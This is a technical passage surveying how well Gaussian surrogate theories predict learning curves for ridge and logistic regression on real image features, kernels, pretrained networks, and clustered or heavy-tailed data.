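No formula describes the distribution of photographs, so nobody can prove that features computed from photographs have concentrated quadratic forms. The Gaussian surrogate therefore has to be tested on real data by experiment. Experimenters usually calculate a learning curve from all $N$ labelled images, using the recipe for real datasets given earlier. They then train the readout on random subsets of $n$ images and compare the measured errors with the curve.

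### Ridge regression on digits and clothes

Loureiro and colleagues ran this test in 2021 on the handwritten digits of MNIST, labeling even digits $+1$ and odd digits $-1$. They fitted the readout with the square loss and a ridge penalty of 0.01 to four kinds of features. The first was the 784 raw pixels, and the second was 1,953 random features with the error function as activation. The third was the 1,953 outputs of a scattering transform, a cascade of wavelet filters that needs no training. The fourth came from the kernel that random features approach as their number grows, and they computed its covariance from 39,060 random features. In every case, the errors, averaged over ten random subsets, followed the calculated curves, including the position of the double descent peak.

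The same method worked for features that a network had learned. Loureiro and colleagues trained a three-layer ReLU network, with 2,352 neurons in each hidden layer, to tell clothes worn above the waist from clothes worn below it. They used all of Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothes. They saved the hidden layers before training and after 5, 50 and 200 epochs (passes through the data), then fitted a new readout to each version with a penalty of $10^{-5}$. The training and test errors agreed closely with the theory for all four versions.

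Over 200 epochs, training reduced the rank of the features' covariance matrix from 2,352, which is full rank, to 380. With such a small penalty, this moves the calculated double descent peak from about 2,352 samples to about 380.

The comparison is still valid even though the network was trained on every label, including those of the images later used for testing. The theory takes the trained feature map as given and treats the whole dataset as the population, so a random subset is a fair sample. However, the low errors do not show how well the network would do on new images.

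### Why the curves drift apart near the full dataset

The recipe works only when $n$ is well below $N$. Loureiro and colleagues saw it fail as $n$ approached $N$ when they used a kernel method to classify handwritten eights and nines, with 7,000 images in total. The match also got worse when they estimated the covariances from fewer images over the same range of $n$.

The cause is overfitting in the estimate of the teacher. If we regress all $N$ labels on $p$ features, the residual variance is about $1-p/N$ times its true value, provided the unexplained part of the labels behaves like noise. With 60,000 images, this factor is 0.97 for 1,953 features but 0.35 for 39,060. (Loureiro and colleagues give the size of the dataset as 60,000 in one place and 70,000 in another.) The recipe gets the total variance $\rho$ of the labels right, so it counts the variance missing from the residual as signal,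 mostly in directions with small eigenvalues.

At small $n$ this mistake is harmless because the effective penalty $\Lambda$ is far above those eigenvalues. The student learns nothing in those directions, so the formula counts their variance as error whether it is signal or noise. As $n$ grows, $\Lambda$ falls, and the formula predicts that the student learns a signal that exists only in this particular collection of images.

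The effect also occurs on data other than MNIST. In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) estimated a kernel's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions from 25,000 images, and their predictions got worse as the training set approached that size.

### Kernel regression

An infinitely wide network trained by gradient descent behaves like regression with one particular kernel, the neural tangent kernel. This is one reason many tests of the ridge formula use kernels.

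Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derived the formula by calculating how the fit changes when one sample is added. The change is a fraction whose denominator contains a quadratic form in the new sample's features, and they replaced the numerator and the denominator by their averages. This is accurate when quadratic forms concentrate, a condition the later proofs also require. In their first test, the inputs were uniform on a sphere, and teacher and student both used the neural tangent kernel of a four-layer ReLU network. The measured errors agreed with the theory separately for each polynomial degree in the target. Uniform points on a sphere are about the most favourable data possible, so this test is better evidence for the derivation than for the formula's accuracy on real images.

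*Kernel alignment risk estimator* (Jacot, Şimşek and colleagues, 2020) estimates the test error from the training set alone. The estimate was close to the measured error for several classical kernels on MNIST and on Higgs, a dataset of simulated particle collisions. Karkada and colleagues also cite *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) among the papers with experiments in which the ridge formula had only a small error even at modest $n$.

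To use the formula, one normally has to measure the kernel's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions by diagonalising a large matrix of similarities between images. Karkada and colleagues removed this step in 2025. They start from the covariance matrix of the raw pixels, with eigenvalues $\gamma_1,\gamma_2,\dots$, and treat the images themselves as Gaussian. For a wide kernel, the eigenfunctions are then approximately products of Hermite polynomials in the principal components of the images. A product with degree $\alpha_i$ in component $i$ has the eigenvalue

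$$c_\ell\prod_i\gamma_i^{\alpha_i},\qquad \ell=\sum_i\alpha_i .$$

The constant $c_\ell$ comes from expanding the kernel in powers of the inner product of two inputs of typical length. For example, the product of the first two components has the eigenvalue $c_2\gamma_1\gamma_2$. The prediction also requires the target's coefficient on each polynomial. Karkada and colleagues estimate these coefficients by evaluating 30,000 polynomials on 80,000 labelled images and orthogonalizing the results, starting with the lowest degree. Without orthogonalization, they overestimated some coefficients because the polynomials overlap slightly on data that are not exactly Gaussian, and the predicted curves for real labels were often far off.

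Karkada and colleagues' predicted learning curves matched the measured ones on CIFAR-5m (over five million generated images in the style of CIFAR-10), photographs of house numbers and small ImageNet images. The targets included single polynomials and real labels, such as vehicles against animals, and the kernels included the neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network. The unequal variances of the principal components were essential. When they modelled the images as Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, the predicted curve was clearly wrong.

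These predictions rest on two separate Gaussian assumptions. Gaussian equivalence concerns the features of the kernel, while the formula for the eigenvalues also assumes Gaussian pixels, which is a much stronger claim. Karkada and colleagues found three ways to break the stronger claim:

- If the kernel is too narrow, high-degree polynomials get eigenvalues as large as low-degree ones, and the approximation breaks down.
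- Kernels with a cusp, such as the Laplace kernel, need inputs of nearly equal length. This requires an effective dimension, $(\sum_i\gamma_i)^2/\sum_i\gamma_i^2$, of about 20 or more. CIFAR-5m has only about 9, which is enough for the smooth Gaussian kernel. For the others, Karkada and colleagues partly equalised the variances and rescaled every image to the same length.
- The data can be too far from Gaussian. With a Gaussian kernel and 8,000 samples, the predicted eigenvalues and eigenfunctions got steadily worse from CIFAR-10 to house numbers to MNIST to a table of mushroom characteristics.

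The poor result on MNIST is consistent with the earlier success on that dataset, because Loureiro and colleagues measured the feature covariance directly instead of assuming Gaussian pixels.

In low dimension the ridge formula can fail even with the exact eigenvalues. Tomasini, Sclocchi and Wyart (2022), in *Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression*, studied the Laplace kernel on two classes, with an input density that vanishes like $|x_1|^\chi$ at distance $|x_1|$ from the boundary between them. In one dimension and without a penalty, the fitted function interpolates between neighbouring samples, so nearly all of its error comes from the gap between the last sample of one class and the first of the other. This gap holds a fraction of about $1/n$ of the inputs, and the test error falls like $1/n$ for every $\chi$. The ridge formula predicts $n^{-(2\chi+2)/(\chi+2)}$,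 which is $n^{-4/3}$ for $\chi=1$. It assumes that many small fluctuations average out, but here the error depends on the positions of two samples. A large enough ridge penalty makes the formula valid again. Without one, the predicted exponent becomes correct only as the dimension goes to infinity.

### Pretrained image networks

Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, tested the theory at a much larger scale, on ResNets, which are image networks, with 18 to 101 layers. Most of the networks had been pretrained on ImageNet. They used the neural tangent features of all layers, one for each weight, so there were millions of features. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, ridge regression on these features had a test error of 19.0% with a 34-layer network, compared with 15.9% for retraining the whole network and 33.9% for fitting a readout to the last hidden layer.

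With far more features than images, the measured covariance matrix is a poor estimate of $\Omega$, and Wei and colleagues found that its eigenvalues converge slowly as images are added. They therefore tested generalised cross-validation, which estimates the error on fresh images by multiplying the training error by $(1+V)^2$. They compared this estimate with the measured squared error on fresh images for many values of $n$ and the penalty. Over 90% of the estimates were off by at most 0.09, in both absolute and relative terms. The remaining differences were largest at small penalties and tended to shrink as $n$ grew.

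They also measured how fast the test error falls as the number of training samples $n$ grows, using the best penalty for each $n$. If the error behaves like $n^{-\alpha}$, a larger $\alpha$ means it falls faster.

| Data and network | Correlation of estimate with test error | Measured $\alpha$ | Estimated $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 18 layers, random weights | 0.996 | 0.166 | 0.192 |
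| CIFAR-10, 18 layers, pretrained | 0.999 | 0.162 | 0.182 |
| CIFAR-100, 34 layers, pretrained | 0.996 | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| Flowers-102, 50 layers, pretrained | 0.999 | – | – |
| Food-101, 101 layers, pretrained | 0.979 | 0.099 | 0.085 |

Flowers-102 has only 2,040 images, too few to measure an exponent. A traditional estimate based on the length of the fitted weight vector did badly in the same experiments. It correlated negatively with the test error on all five datasets, with correlations between $-0.48$ and $-0.79$, because the weights grow quickly with more data while the error falls.

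A correct ratio of test to training error is weaker evidence than a correct curve, since the method takes the training error as given. But Wei and colleagues also used the theory to explain why pretraining helps. The student learns roughly the first $n$ directions, so its error is about $\sum_{i>n}\omega_i\beta_i^2$. If the eigenvalues fall like $\omega_i\sim i^{-1-\gamma}$ and the squared coefficients of the target like $\beta_i^2\sim i^{-\delta}$, this error falls like $n^{-(\gamma+\delta)}$. On CIFAR-100, pretraining lowered $\gamma$ from 0.482 to 0.257, although one would expect it to compress the features into fewer directions and so raise $\gamma$. But it raised $\delta$ by more, from $-0.466$ to $-0.128$, which means that the target lies much more in the leading directions after pretraining.

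The resulting estimates of $\alpha$ are 0.016 for the random network and 0.128 for the pretrained one, and the measured values were 0.014 and 0.124. At the measured rates, ten times as much data lowers the error by about 3% for the random network and 25% for the pretrained one.

Wei and colleagues proved that generalised cross-validation works whenever the sample covariance obeys a standard law of random matrix theory. They could not check this law directly for their features, but they confirmed that two of its consequences were consistent with each other. Karkada and colleagues relied on the same ridge formula three years later and reported no new difficulties. All of this evidence concerns squared error.

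### Logistic regression on generated and real images

The logistic loss depends on the whole distribution of the scores, so it is a stricter test. Loureiro and colleagues first applied it to images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns 100 independent Gaussian numbers into a colour image in the style of CIFAR-10. A teacher network provided the labels. They had trained it on real CIFAR-10 images to separate odd-numbered from even-numbered classes, and its test accuracy was about 75%. For the student features, they trained a separate three-layer network on 30,000 generated images and saved its hidden layers at the start of training and after 5, 50 and 200 epochs.

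Because a GAN can produce any number of images, they could estimate the three covariance matrices from a million samples, which avoids the drift that appears as the training set nears the size of the full dataset. They then fitted new readouts on fresh images with very weak regularization. The training losses and classification errors agreed very well with the theory for all four versions of the features. The theory also correctly predicted the surprising result that untrained features gave a lower test error than features from early in training.

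Loureiro and colleagues fitted logistic regression with a penalty of 0.01 to the 1,024 pixels of grey-scale CIFAR-10 pictures, using the real labels to separate animals from non-animals. The theory did not describe the results well, although it did for the corresponding experiment with generated pictures. At $n=2{,}048$, the histogram of scores fitted the predicted bell curve for the generated pictures but deviated from it for the real ones, most visibly in the tails.

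The histogram shows that the scores on real pictures are not Gaussian, which is enough to change the learning curve with the logistic loss. But this may not be the whole explanation, because the labels changed too. A known teacher produced the labels in the GAN experiment, whereas real class labels do not determine a signal.

The square-loss mismatch in classification error mentioned earlier occurred on MNIST parity with a penalty of 0.01, where the theory does predict the squared error. Such a mismatch is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose the labels are $+1$ and $-1$, the squared error is 0.05, and the score is the best linear prediction of the label, so that $m=q=0.95$. Each misclassified image has a squared error of at least 1, so at most 5% of the images can be misclassified. The Gaussian formula gives $\arccos(\sqrt{0.95})/\pi\approx7.2\%$, which exceeds this bound.

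### Random teachers and random labels on real images

Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, kept real images but replaced their labels. They passed MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and grey-scale CIFAR-10 through a layer of random features, with a different activation (error function, tanh or sign) for each dataset. They then drew a random teacher vector in this feature space, almost certainly unrelated to the image classes. The regression label was the teacher's output plus noise of variance $\Delta$, either 0.3 or 3, and the classification label was the sign of the same noisy output.

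With a vanishing penalty, the training and test errors of ridge and logistic regression on all three datasets matched those of the simplest surrogate, independent Gaussian features with variance 1. The true covariance matrix does not affect these errors because, without a penalty, multiplying the features by an invertible matrix leaves the fitted scores unchanged. For regression with $n>p$, the surrogate's test error is $\Delta/(1-p/n)$ and its training error is $\Delta(1-p/n)$, as derived earlier. Pesce and colleagues also ran ridge regression on CIFAR-10 and logistic regression on MNIST with penalties of 0.1, 1 and 10. The covariance matters in these cases, and a surrogate with the measured covariance gave the right curves.

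They also ran ridge regression on grey-scale CIFAR-10 images, replacing the random layer with raw pixels, the scattering transform or orthogonal random projections. The training error still matched the Gaussian formula perfectly, but the test error clearly deviated from it.

The training error would agree with the surrogate's prediction for practically any features, so this agreement is not evidence for the surrogate. The teacher is linear in the student's features, so the fit removes the teacher's part of the labels. The residual is the noise minus its projection onto a $p$-dimensional space, and its average square is $\Delta(n-p)/n$ for any linearly independent features. The test error does depend on how much the sample covariance differs from the true one, so only the test error tests the surrogate. Pesce and colleagues attribute the deviation to groups of images with different covariances.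 A random layer presumably makes these covariances more alike.

Loureiro and colleagues had found good agreement for the scattering transform with real labels. Their experiment used MNIST instead of CIFAR-10 and included a ridge penalty, which dampens the directions with the smallest sample eigenvalues. Either difference might explain the discrepancy, but neither group varied them separately.

Purely random labels are the extreme case of this design, because there is nothing to learn and only the training loss is of interest. Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues proved in 2022 that for data made of several Gaussian clusters, the training loss on random labels is the same as for a single Gaussian. Pesce and colleagues recover this as the limit of infinite noise. Part of this result dates to 1965, when Thomas Cover showed that the chance of separating randomly labelled points with a linear rule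 depends only on $n$ and $p$, provided the points are in general position. In high dimension, the separation almost always succeeds for $n<2p$ and almost always fails for $n>2p$. Real images in general position must therefore show the same threshold as Gaussian vectors, so finding it in a test with random labels gives no information about the distribution of the images.

With a random teacher and finite noise, the threshold lies above $2p$ and could in principle depend on the features, but in the experiments of Pesce and colleagues with random layers, it matched the threshold for Gaussian data. Real images with labels from a random teacher can thus follow the Gaussian theory under the logistic loss. This suggests that the relation between the images and their real labels contributed to the failure on CIFAR-10, though the raw-pixel experiments show that the images themselves also cause deviations.

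### Networks trained in the lazy regime

A network trains lazily if its hidden weights move so little that its feature map barely changes. In 2024, Schröder and colleagues examined this case with a three-layer tanh network and Gaussian inputs of dimension 1,000. They trained all layers on 1,400 samples for 3,000 steps at a small learning rate, then fitted new readouts by ridge regression with a cross-validated penalty. To predict the test error, they put the trained weights into their recursion for the covariances of random layers, although no theorem justifies this for weights that depend on data. The predictions matched the test error well for both the trained and untrained networks.

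The trained network, like a random one, acts like a linear map of the input plus noise, $W_{\rm eff}\,x+C_{\rm eff}^{1/2}\xi$, and training changes only $W_{\rm eff}$ and $C_{\rm eff}$. The trained features emphasise some input directions, which helped when the new readout had few samples. With many samples this emphasis was harmful, and plain ridge regression on the raw inputs did better than the trained features, even though the trained network had already used 1,400 additional samples.

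In 2025, Karkada and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 8,192 neurons outside the lazy regime, where the first-layer weights change substantially. Each network learned a single Hermite polynomial of its inputs, which were either Gaussian vectors or CIFAR-5m images. The researchers measured the training time needed to reduce the error to 0.1. In the lazy regime, theory predicts that this time is inversely proportional to the polynomial's kernel eigenvalue, and their experiments confirmed it. When the networks learned features, the time scaled as the inverse square root of the eigenvalue, so a polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller took about 10 times as long to learn, instead of 100 times.

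The kernel eigenvalues computed from the pixel covariance alone gave the order in which networks learn different polynomials. The experiment tests the Gaussian description of the inputs, not whether the networks' learned features satisfy Gaussian equivalence.

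## Clustered and heavy-tailed features

Features computed from images often form clusters, such as one for each kind of object. The experiments on raw CIFAR-10 pixels suggested that clusters can make the Gaussian prediction inaccurate. Clusters with different centres give the score distribution several peaks, which matters for classification errors and for losses other than the square loss. Clusters with different covariances prevent quadratic forms from concentrating around a single value, which matters even for ridge regression. Feature vectors whose length varies from sample to sample have the same effect as unequal covariances.

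### When one Gaussian is enough

Besides their random-teacher experiments on images, Pesce and colleagues analysed a Gaussian mixture model, in which each feature vector comes from one of a fixed number of Gaussian clusters, with cluster $c$ having mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$. The labels come from a linear teacher, with noise added to its output or the sign taken. The learning-curve equations resemble those for a single Gaussian, except that each cluster has its own $V$, $q$, $m$ and mean score. Pesce and colleagues derived them with the replica method and state that an existing proof for mixtures carries over.

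A single Gaussian with mean zero gives the same training and test errors as clustered data if all clusters share one covariance, the teacher's direction has no overlap with the cluster centres, and the loss and teacher are unchanged when the signs of the score and the label are both reversed. A teacher direction drawn at random satisfies the overlap condition in high dimension. When these conditions hold, the labels carry no information about the clusters, so training does not push the weights toward any centre. The scores in every cluster then have mean zero and, because the covariances are equal, the same Gaussian distribution. The number of samples at which the two classes stop being linearly separable is also the same as for the single Gaussian.

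Pesce and colleagues also showed that unequal covariances do not change the training error of least squares without a penalty. For $n>p$, it keeps the value that the previous section found for practically any features,

$$\frac{(\alpha-1)\,\Delta}{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac np,$$

where $\Delta$ is the variance of the label noise.

The test error depends on the cluster covariances. In a counterexample by Pesce and colleagues, 80% of the samples come from a cluster with variance 0.1 in half of the directions and 1.9 in the other half. The remaining 20% come from a cluster with these variances swapped. The simulated test errors followed the mixture equations and deviated from the single-Gaussian curve. At $n=2p$ without a penalty, the mixture equations give an excess test error (the test error minus the noise variance) of about $1.37\,\Delta$, compared with $1.0\,\Delta$ for a single Gaussian.

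### Targets that point toward the cluster centres

Real labels usually depend on the cluster, since the points in a cluster of shoes are mostly labelled "shoe". Pesce and colleagues exactly solved a simple case of this kind, ridge regression on two equally likely clusters centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, each with identity covariance. The error differs from that on standard Gaussian data by a term proportional to the squared overlap between the teacher and $\mu$.

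For example, suppose each centre lies two standard deviations from the midpoint, and the teacher's weight vector has length 1 and points at one of the centres. The noise variance is 0.25, and setting $n=1.2p$ and $\lambda=0.58$ makes the effective penalty $\Lambda$ equal to 1. The standard Gaussian predicts a test error of 0.63, but the error on the clusters is 0.49.

This comparison leaves out the spread between the centres, however. The full covariance of the mixture is $I+\mu\mu^\top$, so the variance along $\mu$ is 5 instead of 1. Putting this into the earlier ridge formula gives

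$$E_{\rm test}=\frac{0.25+5\,(1/6)^2}{1-\frac{1}{1.2}\,(1/2)^2}\approx0.49 .$$

The agreement is exact for every overlap, penalty and sample size, because the ridge formula with the full covariance reduces algebraically to the expression of Pesce and colleagues. So for ridge regression with a linear target, the Gaussian surrogate remains accurate even when the target is aligned with the centres, provided the surrogate has the covariance of the whole mixture. Without a penalty and with $n>p$, even the standard Gaussian gives the right error. The fitted weights then equal the teacher's weights plus a noise term that does not depend on the teacher.

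The same calculation helps explain why the recipe of Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues predicts ridge regression curves on real images, even though real labels correlate with the clusters. Pesce and colleagues, who raise this puzzle, suggest that a teacher with more features than samples can reproduce the labels while remaining nearly uncorrelated with the cluster structure. A simpler explanation is that the recipe uses the covariance measured over all images, which includes the spread between the class centres.

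For logistic regression, Pesce and colleagues also found that even a small overlap between the teacher and the cluster centres moved the training error away from the standard-Gaussian prediction. Using the full covariance does not generally correct the prediction in this case, because the signal and the score both have two-peaked distributions.

### A classifier whose scores have two humps

Suppose a fixed readout scores inputs from two equally common classes, labeled $+1$ and $-1$. The scores in each class are Gaussian with variance 1, with mean $1.3$ for the label $+1$ and $-1.3$ for the label $-1$. The readout makes a mistake when a score has the wrong sign, which happens with probability $\Phi(-1.3)\approx9.7\%$, where $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function.

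A single-Gaussian surrogate needs a signal $s$ that is jointly Gaussian with the score $a$, with the label equal to the sign of $s$. Over both classes together, the score has mean zero and variance $1+1.3^2=2.69$, and its covariance with the label is 1.3. If $s$ and $a$ have correlation $r$, the covariance between the sign of $s$ and $a$ is $r\sqrt{2.69}\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Setting this equal to 1.3 gives $r\approx0.993$, and the predicted error rate is

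$$\frac{\arccos(0.993)}{\pi}\approx3.7\% .$$

The surrogate underestimates the error by a factor of more than two. A single Gaussian has many scores close to zero, which add little to the covariance with the label, so signal and score have to agree almost everywhere for the covariance to reach 1.3. If the label itself is used as the signal, as in the recipe for ridge regression, the surrogate overestimates the error. The correlation is then $1.3/\sqrt{2.69}\approx0.79$ and the predicted error rate is 21%.

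If the class means are $\pm2$, the required correlation is 1.12, which exceeds 1, so no such signal exists. A signal exists only for means up to about $\pm1.32$, where the true error rate is 9.3%. For scores of this shape, a sign teacher with matching moments therefore cannot reproduce a more accurate readout. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues had left open whether some sign teacher could reproduce classification curves on real data, but none can for well-separated classes like these.

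### One Gaussian per class

The natural fix is to use the class as the label and replace the features in each class with Gaussian features that have that class's mean and covariance. In the example above, this surrogate gives the correct 9.7%, because the score is Gaussian within each class.

In *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models*, Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues (2021) proved exact formulas for learning curves on mixtures of any fixed number of Gaussian clusters with arbitrary means and covariances. The formulas hold for any convex loss and penalty. They also found several classification tasks on real data where the learning curve predicted by a Gaussian mixture came close to the measured one.

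Seddik, Louart and colleagues (2020), in *Random Matrix Theory Proves that Deep Learning Representations of GAN-data Behave as…*, give one reason to expect this from deep features. Every common layer, from convolutions to pooling, has a bounded slope, so the features a network computes from GAN images are bounded-slope transformations of Gaussian vectors, which have concentrated quadratic forms, as noted earlier. The bound must stay fixed as the networks grow, which isn't guaranteed because the slopes of successive layers multiply. Generators such as BigGAN cap the largest singular value of each weight matrix during training, which helps limit the product.

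Seddik and colleagues then studied the matrix of inner products between the feature vectors of $n$ samples from several classes. They proved that, in the proportional regime, this matrix behaves to first order like that of a Gaussian mixture with the same class means and covariances. The eigenvalues and leading eigenvectors agreed with this result in experiments with BigGAN images and several standard feature networks, and simulations with real ImageNet photographs were similar. Methods that work directly with these eigenvalues and eigenvectors, such as spectral clustering, therefore behave as they would on Gaussian clusters. The result does not by itself determine the learning curve of a logistic classifier.

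*Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (Dandi, Stephan and colleagues, 2023) proved equivalence for the errors themselves. Its theorem extends the condition of Saeed and Montanari from one Gaussian to several, requiring the score on a fresh input to be nearly Gaussian within each class for every readout the student may choose. The training error then has the same limit for the true features and for the mixture, and under a further smoothness condition the test error does too. Unlike earlier theorems, this one allows the label to be any function of the class. The loss need not be convex.

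Mai and Liao object that one cannot verify this condition from the distribution of the data, but Dandi and colleagues verified it for a layer of random features applied to inputs drawn from a Gaussian mixture. Moving the centre of a cluster by a bounded amount shifts the input of each neuron by only about $1/\sqrt d$. The cluster therefore acts like a standard Gaussian input to a layer whose neurons have slightly different activation functions, and the known central limit theorems for random features still apply. The activation must be smooth and have mean zero, and as before no readout weight may be much larger than the rest.

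To test the theorem beyond its assumptions, Dandi and colleagues trained a generative network on Fashion-MNIST and passed the images it generated through 1,176 random tanh features. They used ridge and logistic regression to distinguish odd-numbered from even-numbered classes, both on these features and on ten Gaussian clusters with the measured class means and covariances. For both methods, the training and test errors in the two cases agreed closely. Because the images were generated, the result is weaker evidence about real photographs.

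### When class means and covariances are not enough

Mai and Liao studied a model that is only slightly more general than a Gaussian mixture. They build the feature vector from independent factors,

$$\varphi=\sum_{k=1}^p(y\,s_k+e_k)\,v_k,$$

where $y=\pm1$ is the class, the $v_k$ are fixed directions, and the $e_k$ are independent noise variables with mean zero, variance 1 and a symmetric distribution. A fixed, finite number of factors are informative, which means that $s_k>0$, and the others contain only noise. If all the $e_k$ are Gaussian, the model is a mixture of two Gaussians. Quadratic forms concentrate for any choice of noise, so the difficulty lies elsewhere.

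In the proportional regime, the score of the trained readout on a fresh input behaves like

$$a=y\,m+\sum_{k\ \text{informative}}\psi_k\,e_k+\sigma_a\,g,$$

with $g$ a standard Gaussian. The many uninformative factors together produce the Gaussian term, whatever their individual distributions. The informative factors are few and each has a large weight, so no central limit theorem smooths them out.

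Consider a single informative factor with $s_1=\sqrt2$ and noise $e_1=\pm1$, as in one of their simulations, and with orthogonal directions $v_k$ of length 1. In class $+1$ the factor is either 2.41 or 0.41, and in class $-1$ it is either $-2.41$ or $-0.41$. A readout that uses only this factor never makes a mistake. The Gaussian mixture with the same class means and covariances predicts an error rate of 7.9% for the same readout. A readout trained on finite data also picks up noise from the other directions, and the comparison depends on how large its weight $\psi_1$ is relative to that noise:

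| $\psi_1/\sigma_a$ | True error rate | One Gaussian per class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.4% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| 4 | 2.4% | 8.5% |
| no noise | 0% | 7.9% |

The mixture predicts too low an error when the noise is strong and too high an error when it is weak. Mai and Liao state that the error rates agree if and only if the noise in the informative factors is Gaussian. The second row shows that they can also coincide by accident, so a match at a single sample size is weak evidence for Gaussian factors.

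The loss determines whether training can use the non-Gaussian shape of the features. Each training sample changes the weights by an amount that depends on its score. Under the square loss, this amount is linear in the score, so the distribution of the fitted weights depends only on the class means and covariances. A square-loss classifier trained on the Gaussian mixture therefore does as well on real test data as one trained on the real data. Its error rate on the mixture still differs from its error rate on real data, because the test scores have a different shape. Under the logistic loss, the amount is nonlinear in the score, and training on the real features gives different weights from training on the mixture.

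Earlier work had shown that the square loss is optimal for Gaussian mixtures. Mai and Liao found that this no longer holds when an informative factor takes only two values. In their simulation with $p=200$ and $n=800$, with the penalty tuned for each loss, the logistic loss beat the square loss on data with such a factor but not on the matching Gaussian mixture.

They then trained classifiers on 512 real images from Fashion-MNIST, using the leading principal components in place of the informative factors. For coats against sandals, these components had strongly skewed distributions, and accuracy differed greatly from that on the matching Gaussian mixture for all three losses they tried (square, logistic and squared hinge). The square loss also gave a worse classifier than the other two. For dresses against sneakers, the components looked roughly Gaussian, accuracy on the mixture was much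 closer to accuracy on the real images, and the choice of loss made little difference. A model with one Gaussian per class can therefore predict accuracy well for one pair of classes but not for another pair from the same dataset.

Yaakoubi and colleagues study features that consist of a structured signal in a low-dimensional subspace plus independent Gaussian noise. In their characterisation, the average of the fitted weights lies in a subspace of the same dimension, which they obtain from the signal's subspace by correcting for the noise covariance and the penalty. Any departure of the score from a Gaussian comes from the signal along these few directions, so a more accurate surrogate would need the signal's true distribution only in that subspace.

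Two classes can also have the same mean and covariance. In *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently*, Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023) drew one class from a standard Gaussian and the other from a distribution that differed only along one hidden direction, where it was non-Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. A surrogate with one Gaussian per class makes the two classes identical, so it predicts a 50% error rate for every method. In their experiments, neural networks with trained hidden layers learned to tell the classes apart from on the order of $d^2$ samples, while random features did no better than guessing. The surrogate therefore predicted the error correctly for the frozen layer but not for networks that learn their features.

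Székely and colleagues also cite a CIFAR-10 experiment by Refinetti and others that suggests how much such structure can matter. Removing everything beyond the mean and covariance of each class from the training images lowered the test accuracy of several deep networks by up to 65 percentage points.

### Features whose length varies

The surrogate can fail even for a single cluster centred at zero. Suppose each feature vector is $\varphi_i=\tau_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is a standard Gaussian vector and $\tau_i$ is a random scale, independent of $z_i$, with $\mathbb E[\tau^2]=1$. Photographs with different contrast are a simple example. The covariance matrix is the identity, the same as for $z$. But the quadratic form of sample $i$ is close to $\tau_i^2V$, so it varies across samples however large $p$ is.

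Ordinary least squares with $n>p$ shows the effect in a few lines. The fitted score of a training sample is a weighted average of its own label and the score it would have if left out. The weight on its own label, called the leverage, is $\tau_i^2V/(1+\tau_i^2V)$. The leverages of all samples add up to exactly $p$, so their average is $p/n$:

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{\tau^2V}{1+\tau^2V}\right]=\frac pn .$$

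For a linear teacher with label noise of variance $\Delta$, the excess test error is $V\Delta$, because the error in the fitted weights has expected squared length $V\Delta$.

With Gaussian features and $n=2p$, the equation reads $V/(1+V)=1/2$, so $V=1$. Now let the squared scale be 0.2 or 1.8 with equal chance. The average is still 1, and the equation becomes

$$\frac12\left(\frac{0.2V}{1+0.2V}+\frac{1.8V}{1+1.8V}\right)=\frac12 ,$$

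which has the solution $V=5/3$. The excess test error is $1.67\,\Delta$, compared with $1.0\,\Delta$ for the Gaussian surrogate with the same covariance. The training error is $0.5\,\Delta$ in both cases. The short samples have leverage $1/4$ and the long ones $3/4$. A short sample has as much label noise as a long one but weaker features, so it says less about the weights. Since the leverage is a concave function of $\tau^2$, any variation in length raises the test error of ordinary least squares above the Gaussian value.

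The gap depends strongly on the amount of data. For the same two scales, the excess test errors in units of $\Delta$ are:

| $n/p$ | Gaussian surrogate | Varying length |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 | 26 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.119 |

This failure occurs even with the square loss and a linear target, where the surrogate is otherwise most reliable. It also affects generalised cross-validation, which treats all samples as having the same leverage. At $n=2p$, generalised cross-validation estimates a total test error of $2.0\,\Delta$ from the training error, but the true value is $2.67\,\Delta$. Leave-one-out cross-validation uses each sample's own leverage and gives the correct value.

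The example is a mixture of two Gaussians with mean zero and covariances $0.2I$ and $1.8I$, so using one Gaussian for each scale would correct the prediction. Using one Gaussian per class would not correct it if both scales occur in every class. If the variance of the score within each class of the earlier classifier, with class means $\pm1.3$, is 0.2 or 1.8 instead of always 1, the error rate is 8.4%, but a single Gaussian per class still predicts 9.7%.

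El Karoui doubted in 2010 that real data points all lie close to a sphere, and in a 2018 paper he analysed features of varying length. According to Mai and Liao, he showed that the limiting error of regression with a ridge penalty depends on the distribution of the scale $\tau$ but not on that of the entries of $z$. Gaussian vectors can therefore replace $z$, as long as the true scales are kept.

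Adomaityte, Defilippis and colleagues (2023), in *High-dimensional robust regression under heavy-tailed data*, extended the analysis to scales with very heavy tails, which produce feature distributions such as Student's $t$ and Cauchy and include cases where the features have no finite variance. They used the replica method to derive equations for the learning curve under convex losses. These equations have the same form as in the Gaussian case but average over the scale.

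They also worked out how fast the error in the fitted weights falls when $n/p$ is large. If the features have a finite variance, the error of ridge regression is approximately

$$\frac{\Delta}{\mathbb E[\tau^2]}\cdot\frac pn ,$$

the same as for Gaussian features with that variance. This is why the two columns of the table nearly agree at $n/p=10$. If the density of $\tau$ falls off like $\tau^{-(2a+1)}$ with $a<1$, the variance is infinite and the error falls like $(n/p)^{-1/a}$, which is faster. For Cauchy features, $a=1/2$, so ten times as much data reduces the error by a factor of 100. The rare, extremely long samples carry ordinary label noise but very large features, so they determine the weights precisely. No Gaussian surrogate exists in this case, because there is no covariance matrix to match.

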